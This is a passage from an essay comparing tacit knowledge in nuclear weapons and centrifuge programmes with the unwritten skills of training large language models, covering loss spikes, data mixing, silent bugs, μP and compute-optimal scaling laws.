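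If Sims is right, the figure of 50 designers is a poor measure of how many people a programme needs, because it counts one scarce group and leaves out the machinists, engineers and managers the designers need to build anything. A rival that hired several designers would get their judgement but would have to develop its own ways of combining it with everyone else's work. An organisation that coordinates well can survive the loss of any one expert, because others know enough of that person's work to train a successor.

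Sims also disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi about what happened after the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992. They had feared an accidental uninvention, in which designers with experience of testing would retire and their judgement would be lost. Sims thinks the knowledge changed form more than it vanished. Weapons scientists came to rely on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and they developed new skills in using them.

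It is difficult to tell whether the new skills are as good as the old ones, because the laboratories have given up the nuclear testing that would settle it. The voluntary halt in testing that the United States began in 1958, which lasted about three years, is a worrying precedent. People who had worked through it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as some of the senior designers left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated an effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal.

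The halt after 1992 has been far longer. A designer who was 35 when it began would have turned 69 in 2026. That year, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted much of an issue of its magazine to how it preserves and passes on weapons knowledge, from archives to training courses. The laboratory's managers evidently think keeping this knowledge takes work, which fits either view.

### Kemp's study of centrifuges

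The best evidence that know-how is a weak barrier comes from uranium enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT who had advised the State Department, concluded that nearly every country could now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could block. Kemp supported this with the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and with studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret.

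Kemp's study used a broader method than the weapons research. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that it covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran. Kemp found that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools became good enough to meet a centrifuge's requirements.

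The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used a different method, employed about 12,000 people at its peak. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimated that by the 1960s only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year.

Accounts of the study give different totals, partly because they count different things. Kemp's summary refers to 20 countries and the interview to 21 programmes, which would fit if one country had two. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries got their centrifuges with a minimum of people and technical resources. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* says that 13 of 20 did so without outside help. An earlier article by Kemp, which the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), says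 that at least 20 countries had "built or acquired" the technology, which also covers countries that got it from others. On any of these counts, roughly two-thirds of the countries succeeded more or less alone.

That proportion is high, but it probably overstates how often newcomers succeed, because a small secret project that failed early would be less likely to appear in the records than one that worked. Kemp's conclusion also concerns basic centrifuges that are good enough for a weapons programme, not the advanced ones that enrichment companies use.

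Know-how sometimes travelled with people. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, had helped solve the main mechanical problem of the centrifuge in the Soviet Union. When he was free to leave in 1956, American intelligence agents found him and persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, this led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States and in the European countries behind the enrichment company Urenco. His visit probably saved others a good deal of time, but Kemp's cases suggest that later teams did not need such a visitor.

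Pakistan's experience suggests that borrowed plans can even slow a programme down. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from Urenco, and Pakistan gave up work on its own simpler machine to use them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, reports that the plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and did not explain the designers' choice of certain materials and dimensions. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took two years on average.

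Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the gap, since Pakistan's machine was also more complicated and the country had less industry to draw on. But the case resembles the two failed attempts to learn about the laser from go-betweens. A team that designs its own machine knows why each part is as it is, so it has a better idea of what to change when the machine fails.

Kemp did find one remaining difficulty, which was that a government has to know how to run a research programme. Kemp thought that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed because they did not. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans found a similar pattern in weapons programmes as a whole. By his count, every dedicated programme that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later did. If technical difficulty had been the main obstacle,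 the later programmes should have done better.

Hymans's figures do not prove that bad management was to blame, because later programmes also faced export controls, diplomatic pressure and sometimes attack, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Still, management and coordination are close to what Sims means by transactional knowledge, and a programme cannot buy them along with its equipment.

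### When tacit knowledge is a strong barrier

Kemp and the weapons researchers were partly studying different tasks. Centrifuges make the material for a bomb, but building the bomb is a separate task, and a country could find one easy and the other hard. The differences also suggest when a lack of tacit knowledge will stop newcomers and when it will only delay them.

How much tacit knowledge a newcomer needs depends a great deal on the standard it has to meet. The centrifuge teams Kemp studied needed a machine that worked, and a 1960s design was enough. American designers were trying to improve weapons already close to their limits, where small errors could ruin the result. Much of their judgement was about those errors, and someone content with an older, cruder design would have needed less of it.

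Learners also need to find out quickly whether they are right. An engineer can build one centrifuge, run it, see it break and try again the next week. Once a machine works, a plant consists largely of copies of it. A nuclear test was expensive and politically sensitive, and designers often could not tell from it which part of their model was wrong. In such a field, people who have been through many tests have an advantage that a newcomer can't make up by working harder. Large-model training partly resembles both, since a team can repeat its proxy runs many times but cannot repeat the largest run just for practice.

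General engineering skill can substitute for specialised skill, and it grows over time. Dennis points out that nearly all American physicists of the 1930s had built radios as a hobby, so they could already solder, read a circuit diagram and find a fault when they joined the wartime laboratories. Officials in the early 1960s already saw general engineering skill as important to the centrifuge. The National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified documents, describes American estimates that a country would need about five to eight years, depending on how industrialised it was. By the 1980s more countries had the workshops and engineers needed.

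Before 1991, Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted for a bomb, collected the published research and obtained useful computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled people still held it back.

Newcomers also gain from knowing that a project can succeed. Before 1945 several governments doubted that a bomb was possible and spent little on it. The Soviet Union began an all-out effort only after the Americans had used one, and Britain's test in 1952 helped to persuade the French that they could build one too. The Glasgow physicists got the same help from trusting the Moscow measurements. The original team gives this help without any effort and can hardly prevent it, because a successful test, or a model that anyone can use, is public proof.

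Tacit knowledge should therefore be a strong barrier where a newcomer must match the best current work, gets few and unclear trials, lacks people with related skills and has to coordinate many specialists for the first time. Where most of these conditions are absent, it should delay a determined group by some years and cause some failures. Building the atomic bomb met several of these conditions, but tacit knowledge still did not stop a government that made the bomb a national priority.

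The standard for a frontier model keeps rising, unlike the standard for a basic centrifuge. The countries Kemp studied had to meet a fixed standard while their engineers and tools improved, so more of them could meet it each decade. By analogy, the number of teams able to train a model as good as those of a few years ago should grow steadily, but the number able to match the best current model could stay small if the leading teams learn as fast as the others.

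## Which training skills resist being written down

How hard it is for a newcomer to match the leading teams depends on what those teams know but haven't published. Five parts of training seem to require experience: choosing small experiments, watching a large run, judging data, finding hidden errors and coordinating people. Published reports leave something out about each of them, and why it was left out affects how easily a rival could acquire the skill.

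### Choosing small experiments

A team always has more ideas than it has the compute to test, so somebody has to decide which ideas get a proxy run and whether to believe the result. A technical report normally gives the settings the team chose, perhaps with a graph or two in support. It leaves out the ideas nobody tested, most of the failed tests, and the reasons for trusting an ambiguous result.

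*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such result in full. To choose a batch size for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the team trained small models of three widths at two batch sizes and nine learning rates, 54 runs in all. Halving the batch lowered the loss on the training text by between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent. On text held back from training, the gain was 1.1 per cent for the narrowest model and 0.4 per cent for the widest, while the middle one did very slightly worse. The team still halved the planned batch, from 67 million tokens to 34 million. This may well have been the right choice, but the team could not have settled it from these results alone.

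Sometimes a result holds at every model size a team has tested and then fails at the next one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run whose learning rate came from a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller runs. The loss shot up, although the smaller models had shown no such problem. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), a set of unofficial workshop notes, records a similar difficulty with PaLM, a language model that Google described in 2022. Google's engineers tested ideas on a model with 62 billion parameters, but still had to work out how to adapt the learning rate to one with 540 billion.

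Intuition is most valuable when chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and an exceptional one from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they get the same two insights. The numbers are illustrative, and Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. Some people may also have a knack for "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes at once that most researchers would have to test separately.

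Epoch AI explains why very high salaries are weak evidence of a rare skill. When close to a billion people use a model, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so a company may pay ten times as much for someone who is only slightly better. Top researchers also remember the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. Someone who remembers forty failed experiments will seem to have excellent intuition, even though those failures could be written down in two pages.

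Such a list is concealed knowledge. But some researchers may also guess well about experiments unlike any they have seen. If they can't say how they do it, that ability is uncognised knowledge, like a native speaker's sense of word order. It is very hard to tell from outside how much of a researcher's success comes from each kind of knowledge.

### Watching a run

Once a large training run starts, engineers watch the loss and other measurements and decide whether to intervene. Reports usually give the planned settings and a loss curve, but seldom describe the times when engineers had to intervene.

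The best historical record comes from Meta, which trained the model OPT-175B in the winter of 2021 to 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3. The engineers on call kept a logbook, which runs to 114 pages and covers training from 5 November to 6 January, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was publishing the logbook so that other researchers could build on the work more easily. The logbook also shows how much human effort the run took.

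*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures during a training run on 992 chips, or about one every two days. Each time, someone paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. The paper also estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. *OPT-175B* calculates that the chips were doing useful training between 52 and 59 per cent of the time.

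The loss also diverged repeatedly, which means it rose and did not come back down. The engineers usually lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tightened the limit on how far one batch could move the parameters, switched to a different training algorithm and back again, and installed a newer version of a software library. Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the project at the workshop Teague attended. The team had five engineers and three months. They made about ten false starts in the first month, and they settled most questions by debate, without a formal process for experiments.

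During the run, the engineers noticed that before a divergence, a scaling factor that kept very small numbers from rounding to zero would collapse, and the outputs of the model's last layer would rise sharply. So they began to pick restart points where the factor was still healthy and after which the outputs shrank. Within two months they had turned part of a hunch into a one-sentence rule, and they published it.

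### A loss spike worked through

Meta's figures also show how much computing time the choices took. The team expected training to take about 33 days without interruptions. At 2 million tokens a batch, 300 billion tokens take 150,000 steps, so each step should take about 19 seconds and use 5.2 chip-hours.

Suppose the loss jumps from 2 to 4 halfway through such a run. The probability the model typically gives the correct token has then dropped from about 14 per cent (e⁻²) to about 2 per cent (e⁻⁴). The engineer on call has three main options.

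| Response | Cost on 992 chips | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for ten more steps | 3 minutes (52 chip-hours) if the loss stays high, almost nothing if it recovers | If nobody is watching, eight hours overnight waste 7,900 chip-hours |
| Lower the learning rate | 20 hours (19,600 chip-hours) if the second half of the run then needs 5 per cent more steps | The loss may stay high, because the damage has already happened |
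| Go back 100 steps and skip some data | 32 minutes (520 chip-hours), plus the time to restart | The spike may come back later |

The 5 per cent is an assumption, since nobody knows in advance how much a lower learning rate will slow the run. Assuming also that a chip-hour costs $2, going back would cost about $1,000 and lowering the learning rate would cost nearly $40,000. On 100,000 chips, the same 32 minutes would cost over $100,000.

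Waiting ten steps before going back makes sense if the chance of recovery is better than about one in eleven, since it risks 52 chip-hours to save 520. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to estimate the chance, and experience should help with that. Engineers distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, warns that a wide spike can bring a model's test scores close to random guessing. But both kinds look alike at first. In the first phase of training the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, half the spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but one kept the loss above twice its normal level for 151 steps.

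*COPUS* (2026) recounts that the loss spiked roughly 20 times while Google was training PaLM. The engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches that seemed to have caused it, and the loss did not spike again at the same point. Bad text alone did not explain the spikes, because the same batches caused none when the engineers trained on them from a different checkpoint. A spike seemed to need both particular data and a particular model state. The fix worked even though nobody could say what made the combination dangerous.

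Newer evidence also suggests that the data alone doesn't determine how often a training run has to be rolled back. Two of the models in *K2-Horizon*, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on identical batches at every step. The team had to roll the smaller one back 43 times and the larger one 13 times, each time to a point before the latest checkpoint. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may account for much of the difference.

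The same team wrote down part of the skill as a program. Every half hour, it checked the recent loss of the 375-billion-parameter model, which was normally about 0.9. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went above 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from a checkpoint, which was enough for most spikes.

Automatic restarts were not enough near step 199,555, where the loss jumped to about 18. The program went back to step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in almost the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. An engineer then restarted the run from step 196,000, and it got past the bad stretch. The problem returned a thousand steps later, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before an engineer got past it by going back another 500 steps. The team had deliberately let the program keep trying, because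 repeated failures at one step showed that someone needed to choose a better starting point.

Engineers rolled this model back 40 times. The longest rollback was 4,217 steps, almost 1 per cent of the run. It is unclear how much skill those choices took. An experienced engineer might have gone further back sooner, but a beginner who tried a few distances would also have succeeded, after wasting some computing.

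Recognising a dangerous loss spike is mostly ostensive knowledge, meaning that people learn it by looking at examples. People had to visit a laser laboratory to see examples there, but a loss curve is an image that can be shared. *K2-Horizon* prints a harmless spike beside a ruinous one, so anyone can compare them.

### What teams have learned about preventing spikes

Google's rule deals with a spike that has already happened, and later teams found that spikes can return after it is used. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that triggered spikes in small models, but this only postponed the next one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained far larger models, the biggest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to a checkpoint helped for a while but did not stop the spikes from recurring.

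Chen and colleagues traced one kind of spike to rounding. The last layer of a model gives every possible token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so raising every score by the same amount should change nothing. But the common training algorithm AdamW makes the scores drift together, and chips store many of them in a 16-bit format that is coarse for large numbers. The bfloat16 format, for example, can represent 300 and 302 but nothing in between. Once the scores get that large, rounding erases the small differences that the model needs. The run can look healthy for most of its length and then fail permanently.

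The researchers could prevent these failures by calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers or by training it with a simpler algorithm. Older remedies also worked, including z-loss, a penalty on large scores that Google's team had introduced with PaLM. All of them kept the rounding error small, which probably explains why such different methods all worked. However, the largest model in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, and the team used high learning rates to provoke the spikes, so spikes in the largest runs may have other causes.

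If rounding causes the spikes, some teams may have avoided them without knowing why. A team whose software happened to calculate the last layer in 32-bit numbers would have been safe, and might never have thought to mention it. That would be unrecognised knowledge, much like the short electrical lead in the TEA laser. Meta's team was unlucky in its choice of an older 16-bit format, FP16. Teague reports that someone in Zhang's audience pointed out that FP16 was known to cause instability.

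Other remedies work for reasons that nobody fully understands. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek's engineers noticed that their spikes always came with extreme values in these layers. They capped the values, and after a spike they had the router use a slightly older copy of the parameters for a while. Both measures helped, but *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that the theory behind them is still an open question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes trying several remedies in turn before settling on a penalty on the experts' outputs.

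The American company Arcee was training a 400-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips when the router began sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the loss stopped falling. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the engineers tried three small changes, each of which helped only for a while. They didn't have time to test more fixes one by one, so they made six changes at once, and the run recovered. Another team could probably benefit from copying all six, but Arcee's engineers don't know which ones mattered.

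Some recent training runs have gone much more smoothly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in its whole run, during which the team closely monitored the model's experts and the training algorithm. But *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem, so a team that tries a new design may have to find its own remedy.

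### Judging and mixing data

Before a training run, people read samples of the text, choose filters and decide how much of each source to use. Reports tend to name the main sources and amounts, but not what the team rejected or why. Even Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to be open, are brief on this point. They write that they dropped parts of a large public collection because those parts made small test runs less stable or "were otherwise deemed unsuitable".

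A technical report can reduce a great deal of work to one sentence. Arcee's engineers wanted their smallest model to find a particular fact in a very long text that also contained similar decoys. Training on longer texts raised its score from 0.38 to about 0.55, and improving the choice of data and hyperparameters then raised it to 0.86. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes the final data but covers the steps behind this larger gain in a single sentence.

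Small experiments with data can also mislead. Suppose a team has a small collection of excellent textbooks. In a short proxy run, the model sees each book once, so giving the books a large share of the mixture looks good. In the full run, the same share makes the model train on each book many times, and it learns less from every repeat. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) proposes controlling for repetition and running the small tests at more than one length. Predictions made this way led to better mixtures, and larger models needed fewer test lengths.

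*K2-Horizon* also treated direct comparisons between small runs as unreliable. It predicted how each mixture would score at full scale and chose on that basis, which led to using more web text. The same team had set the proportions for *K2-V2* (2025), the previous model in the series, by rules of thumb, and about a year later it replaced part of that judgement with a calculation.

Most of what reports omit about data is concealed knowledge. A company may regard its mixture as a trade secret, and a full list of discarded sources would be long. The skill of recognising a good document is partly ostensive, or taught by example, since an experienced reader can sort a thousand pages more easily than define what makes a page good. A team can still share that skill by publishing the sorted pages. The university team released its pre-training data and the software that produced it. *K2-Horizon* calls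 these the part of the work that open releases most rarely disclose.

### Finding silent errors

Some errors do not stop a training run. The loss still falls, but the model turns out worse than it should have. Engineers find such errors by noticing that a measurement looks slightly wrong, so they have to know what normal looks like. Reports generally describe the corrected software and leave out the error.

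Hugging Face's engineers had to track down a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, and Meta's engineers had met a similar one about four years earlier. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, Meta's bug wasted some of the early runs used to choose settings for OPT-175B. The notes recommend checking each part of the software with small, cheap tests before an expensive run.

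Arcee's engineers had planned to use z-loss as a safeguard from the start, but a bug set its strength to zero. When they noticed that the model's logits kept growing, they tried to turn the penalty on mid-run. The planned strength destabilized the model, so they had to make the penalty a hundred times weaker.

A strange measurement may also mean nothing. One of the smaller models in *K2-Horizon* lost about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, although its training loss had not spiked. At the next checkpoint the team tested, the model scored higher than it had before the drop. An engineer who sees such a drop has to decide whether to stop training on thousands of chips and look for a bug.

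Silent errors are a clear case of mismatched salience. Someone who fixed a bug two years ago does not think to mention it, and a newcomer does not know to ask. Experts can fill much of this gap if they think about who is reading. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), for example, is a set of slides that teaches practical lessons from real runs to people who know supercomputers but may be new to training large models. Once a bug has been published along with a test that detects it, people can avoid it without experience. Tracing a new bug still takes skill, but good programmers in many other fields have much the same skill.

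### Coordinating the teams

A large run combines the work of people who prepare data, people who keep the chips running and people who develop new methods. Someone has to decide whose changes are ready, whose must wait for the next model, and who gets the chips in the meantime. Reports describe the finished system and list the contributors. *K2-Horizon* includes a timeline for all six models that leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team was preparing data, running tests and waiting for machines. Much of the coordination probably happened in those gaps.

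There is little first-hand evidence about how the largest companies do this. Lambert (2026) interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Speculating as an outsider, Denain thought staff might combine each team's measurements with "some intuitions" about how the teams' work fits together.

Knowing whose warnings to take seriously is what Sims, writing about weapons laboratories, called transactional knowledge. It does not fit well into Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge. A newcomer could read a rival's schedule and organisation chart and still not have it. People learn it by working together, and a rival who hired one of them would get only part of it.

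The barrier grows with the size of the group. Meta's five engineers could settle questions by arguing, but coordination is likely to be much harder at a company where hundreds of people contribute to a model. Some of the work can cross company boundaries, since Arcee's report also credits the staff of DatologyAI, a separate data company.

### Secrets and skills

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. Such secrets are concealed knowledge that somebody has already written down. They may be rare and expensive to discover, but a rival who obtained the file could use them the same day.

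Knowledge is tacit in the stronger sense if a competent newcomer would still lack it after a leading team published everything it had, including its data, code, logs and failed experiments, and answered questions honestly.

| Skill | What a full release would supply | What a newcomer might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Results of past tests, including the failures | A sense of which untested idea to try next |
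| Watching a run | Logs, alarm thresholds, pictures of past spikes | Judgement about a kind of failure that nobody has seen |
| Judging data | Filters, mixtures, rejected sources | Little, except for new kinds of data |
| Finding silent errors | Corrected code and tests | Practice in tracing new errors |
| Coordinating teams | Schedules and division of work | Experience of working with one another |

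By this test, most of the claimed know-how is not tacit when the goal is to repeat an existing model. The newcomer would need practice in working as a team, and might waste some computing on mistakes, but could look up nearly everything else. More of the know-how is tacit at the frontier, because a team trying something new has no record to consult. Choosing experiments seems the skill most likely to stay tacit there, and it matters more as each experiment gets more expensive.

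This judgement rests on incomplete evidence. Nearly all the detailed accounts come from teams that chose to be open, and those teams mostly build models somewhat behind the best. The leading companies may have skills that no open team has needed yet, or they may just as easily have the same skills and more secrets.

### How training differs from a physical craft

Model training also leaves far better records than laser building did. A laser builder could put a capacitor in the right spot without noticing, and no document would show it. In model training, people type almost every action as a command or a setting, and software records the result. Even habits that a training team hasn't recognised are therefore usually somewhere in its files, and someone who copied the team's code would copy those habits too.

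Teams can also practise on one another's work, because a training run, unlike a laser or a nuclear test, can be restarted from an earlier point. The release that accompanied *K2-Horizon* includes 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. An engineer with enough chips could resume from a checkpoint saved before a difficult stretch, try a different response and compare the result with the original team's.

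But a log shows what people did, often without their reasons. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a public list from an open research project, links experiments to a discussion, a record of the run and a short conclusion. One conclusion is only that a certain tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, "is the best". A reader can follow the links to find the researchers' reasoning if they wrote it down, but ideas they dismissed in conversation may never have been recorded.

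Training runs do not repeat exactly. When the 375-billion-parameter model was restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, six attempts reached the dangerous step and one got past it. Zhang's team was surprised that the best settings seemed to differ between two generations of Nvidia chips, and it found many of its worst problems hard to reproduce in smaller models. So a newcomer who has every file but different or fewer chips may still have to rediscover some of the settings by experiment.

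## How training skill gets written down or built into tools

Some of the settings that engineers once found by trial and error now come from a formula or a program. Collins named four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, and model training has examples of all four.

Sometimes people notice what they had overlooked just by talking. An audience member at a workshop told Meta's engineers that the number format they had chosen was a known source of trouble. Researchers can also explain a remedy that people had been using without knowing why it worked, as they did when they traced one kind of loss spike to rounding.

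People learn skills from each other that nobody has fully written down. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), the lecture behind the Argonne slides, allowed about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it running. People who attend such a lecture can ask about their own failures. But Foreman also put the slides online, so the lecture is weak evidence that anyone has to learn the material in person.

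Dennis's example of packaging is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and newcomers only have to learn to use it. Particle accelerators have a similar history. In the 1930s even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Companies today can buy an accelerator. Public training frameworks have packaged much of the skill of dividing a model across thousands of chips.

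Choosing settings for a model that is too expensive to train twice is harder to reduce to written rules or tools. Researchers have tried to replace that judgement with rules for copying settings from small models to large ones and with formulas that predict a large model's loss.

### Copying settings from a small model

The best learning rate depends on the size of the model. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image-recognition networks of different widths, where width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest. Practitioners had long guessed a large model's settings from a small one's, with results the paper calls "hit-or-miss at best".

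The reason is easiest to see in a hidden layer, one that lies between the model's input and its output. Each unit there adds up signals from all n units in the layer before. Adam, the algorithm from which AdamW developed, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small the gradient is. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so if the signals have a size of about 1, the sum moves by about n × η. To keep that movement the same in a wider model, engineers have to lower η in proportion to the width:

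η(wide) = η(narrow) × n(narrow) / n(wide)

Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 works best at width 256. A model of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so the rule gives 0.01 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.000625. The width times the learning rate is then 2.56 in both models. Without the correction, it would be about 41 in the wider model.

Yang and a co-author had introduced the full set of rules earlier as the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It lowers the learning rate for the output layer but keeps it fixed for the layer that turns tokens into numbers, because that layer would hardly learn if its rate were lowered too. It also shrinks the output layer's starting weights and changes a scaling factor in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. An engineer writes the large model in this form, tunes a narrow version of it, and copies the settings to the large one.

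The team tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They made a proxy model of about 40 million parameters by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256, and searched for good settings on the proxy. The search took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. They then trained the large model with those settings, and it did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

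This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The new model used a different way of representing word positions, and the team trained it with more precise arithmetic because training kept diverging. They had also retrained the original model to allow for differences in software, but they reported that they had given it the wrong type of attention, a mistake they found after finishing all the experiments.

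Yang and colleagues also released a software package that applies the rules, so users don't need to follow the derivation. The paper also describes a quick test for programming errors. If the rules are implemented correctly, a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one at every stage of training, and an engineer can check this early in a run.

### What the learning-rate rule left out

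Many teams that publish their methods have since used some version of μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 4 used a similar internal technique and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest it did too. But the paper also shows that engineers had misunderstood why μP worked.

The rule left out weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In PyTorch, a popular programming library, the standard version multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. An engineer who follows the rule and cuts η sixteenfold also makes the shrinking sixteen times weaker. Several teams had found that the learning rate transferred well only if they raised λ to compensate, for example from 0.1 to 1.6, but nobody had explained why.

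The rule rests on the assumption that each update lines up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. Kosson and colleagues measured language models of different widths during training and found that the advantage disappeared soon after the start. From then on, weight decay kept the updates in proportion if the engineer had raised λ, the weight decay coefficient. The researchers could get most of the rule's benefit without it by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training.

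*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also describes the method as working mainly in the early stages unless engineers adjust the weight decay. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives a formal proof for a class of multi-layer networks, where earlier work had only informal arguments. The proof and the experiments can both be right, because the theory describes what happens as networks become extremely wide, whereas real models often have batches that are large compared with their width.

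For about three years, engineers had a published rule, a software package and a theory, but could still get poor results on a long run if they followed the rule with PyTorch's default settings. A team whose software happened to use the other kind of weight decay would not have had this problem, and so would have had no reason to mention which kind it used. A written rule can evidently still depend on unrecognised knowledge.

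### A formula for dividing a training budget

A team with a fixed amount of computing has to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

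With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, close to the published values, doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the model penalty, and doubling the text removes about 18 per cent of the text penalty. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The formula gives the split between model size and text that minimises loss. The best model size N grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β).

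Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published a different law in 2020. They put the exponent a at 0.88, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5. If the budget grows a hundredfold, a developer following the OpenAI law would use about 58 times as many parameters and only 1.7 times as much text. A developer following the later law would use ten times as much of each, which keeps the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

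Teams had used the OpenAI law to choose the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own law by training Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters. It outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of computing. For about two years, some of the world's best-equipped laboratories had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

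### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the OpenAI team had not matched the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024). They first reproduced the OpenAI result and then corrected the set-up step by step. The exponents below come from one of their two data sets, and the other gave similar results.

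| Set-up | Exponent a | Problem with the earlier set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.835 | |
| Count the computing done by the last layer | 0.706 | Small models looked much cheaper than they were |
| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 | Some models spent their best run length warming up |
| Match the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.571 | Made little difference |
| Drop that decline, and tune the optimiser and batch size for each model | 0.497 | The smallest models took too few steps |

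The warm-up is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises. The OpenAI team had used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A very small model needs fewer tokens than that in total, so the long warm-up made small models seem to need more text than they did. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters. In the last step they also changed β₂, which controls how far back AdamW averages the sizes of gradients, because the usual value worked badly with small batches.

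This information was public. The OpenAI paper gave the length of the warm-up, and one of its graphs showed that many of the best runs ended before or soon after the warm-up did. But it took four years for anyone to explain how much this mattered. The Moscow physicists had likewise recommended pork fat in their book without making clear how much depended on it. The rival experts had a strong reason to look for the mistake, but they attributed the gap to a detail that explained little of it.

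Porian and colleagues could have found similar settings with about a fourteenth of the computing their search used if they had known beforehand what mattered. Their experiments were small, however, and all three problems fade as models grow, so the problems distort forecasts from small runs more than they harm large runs.

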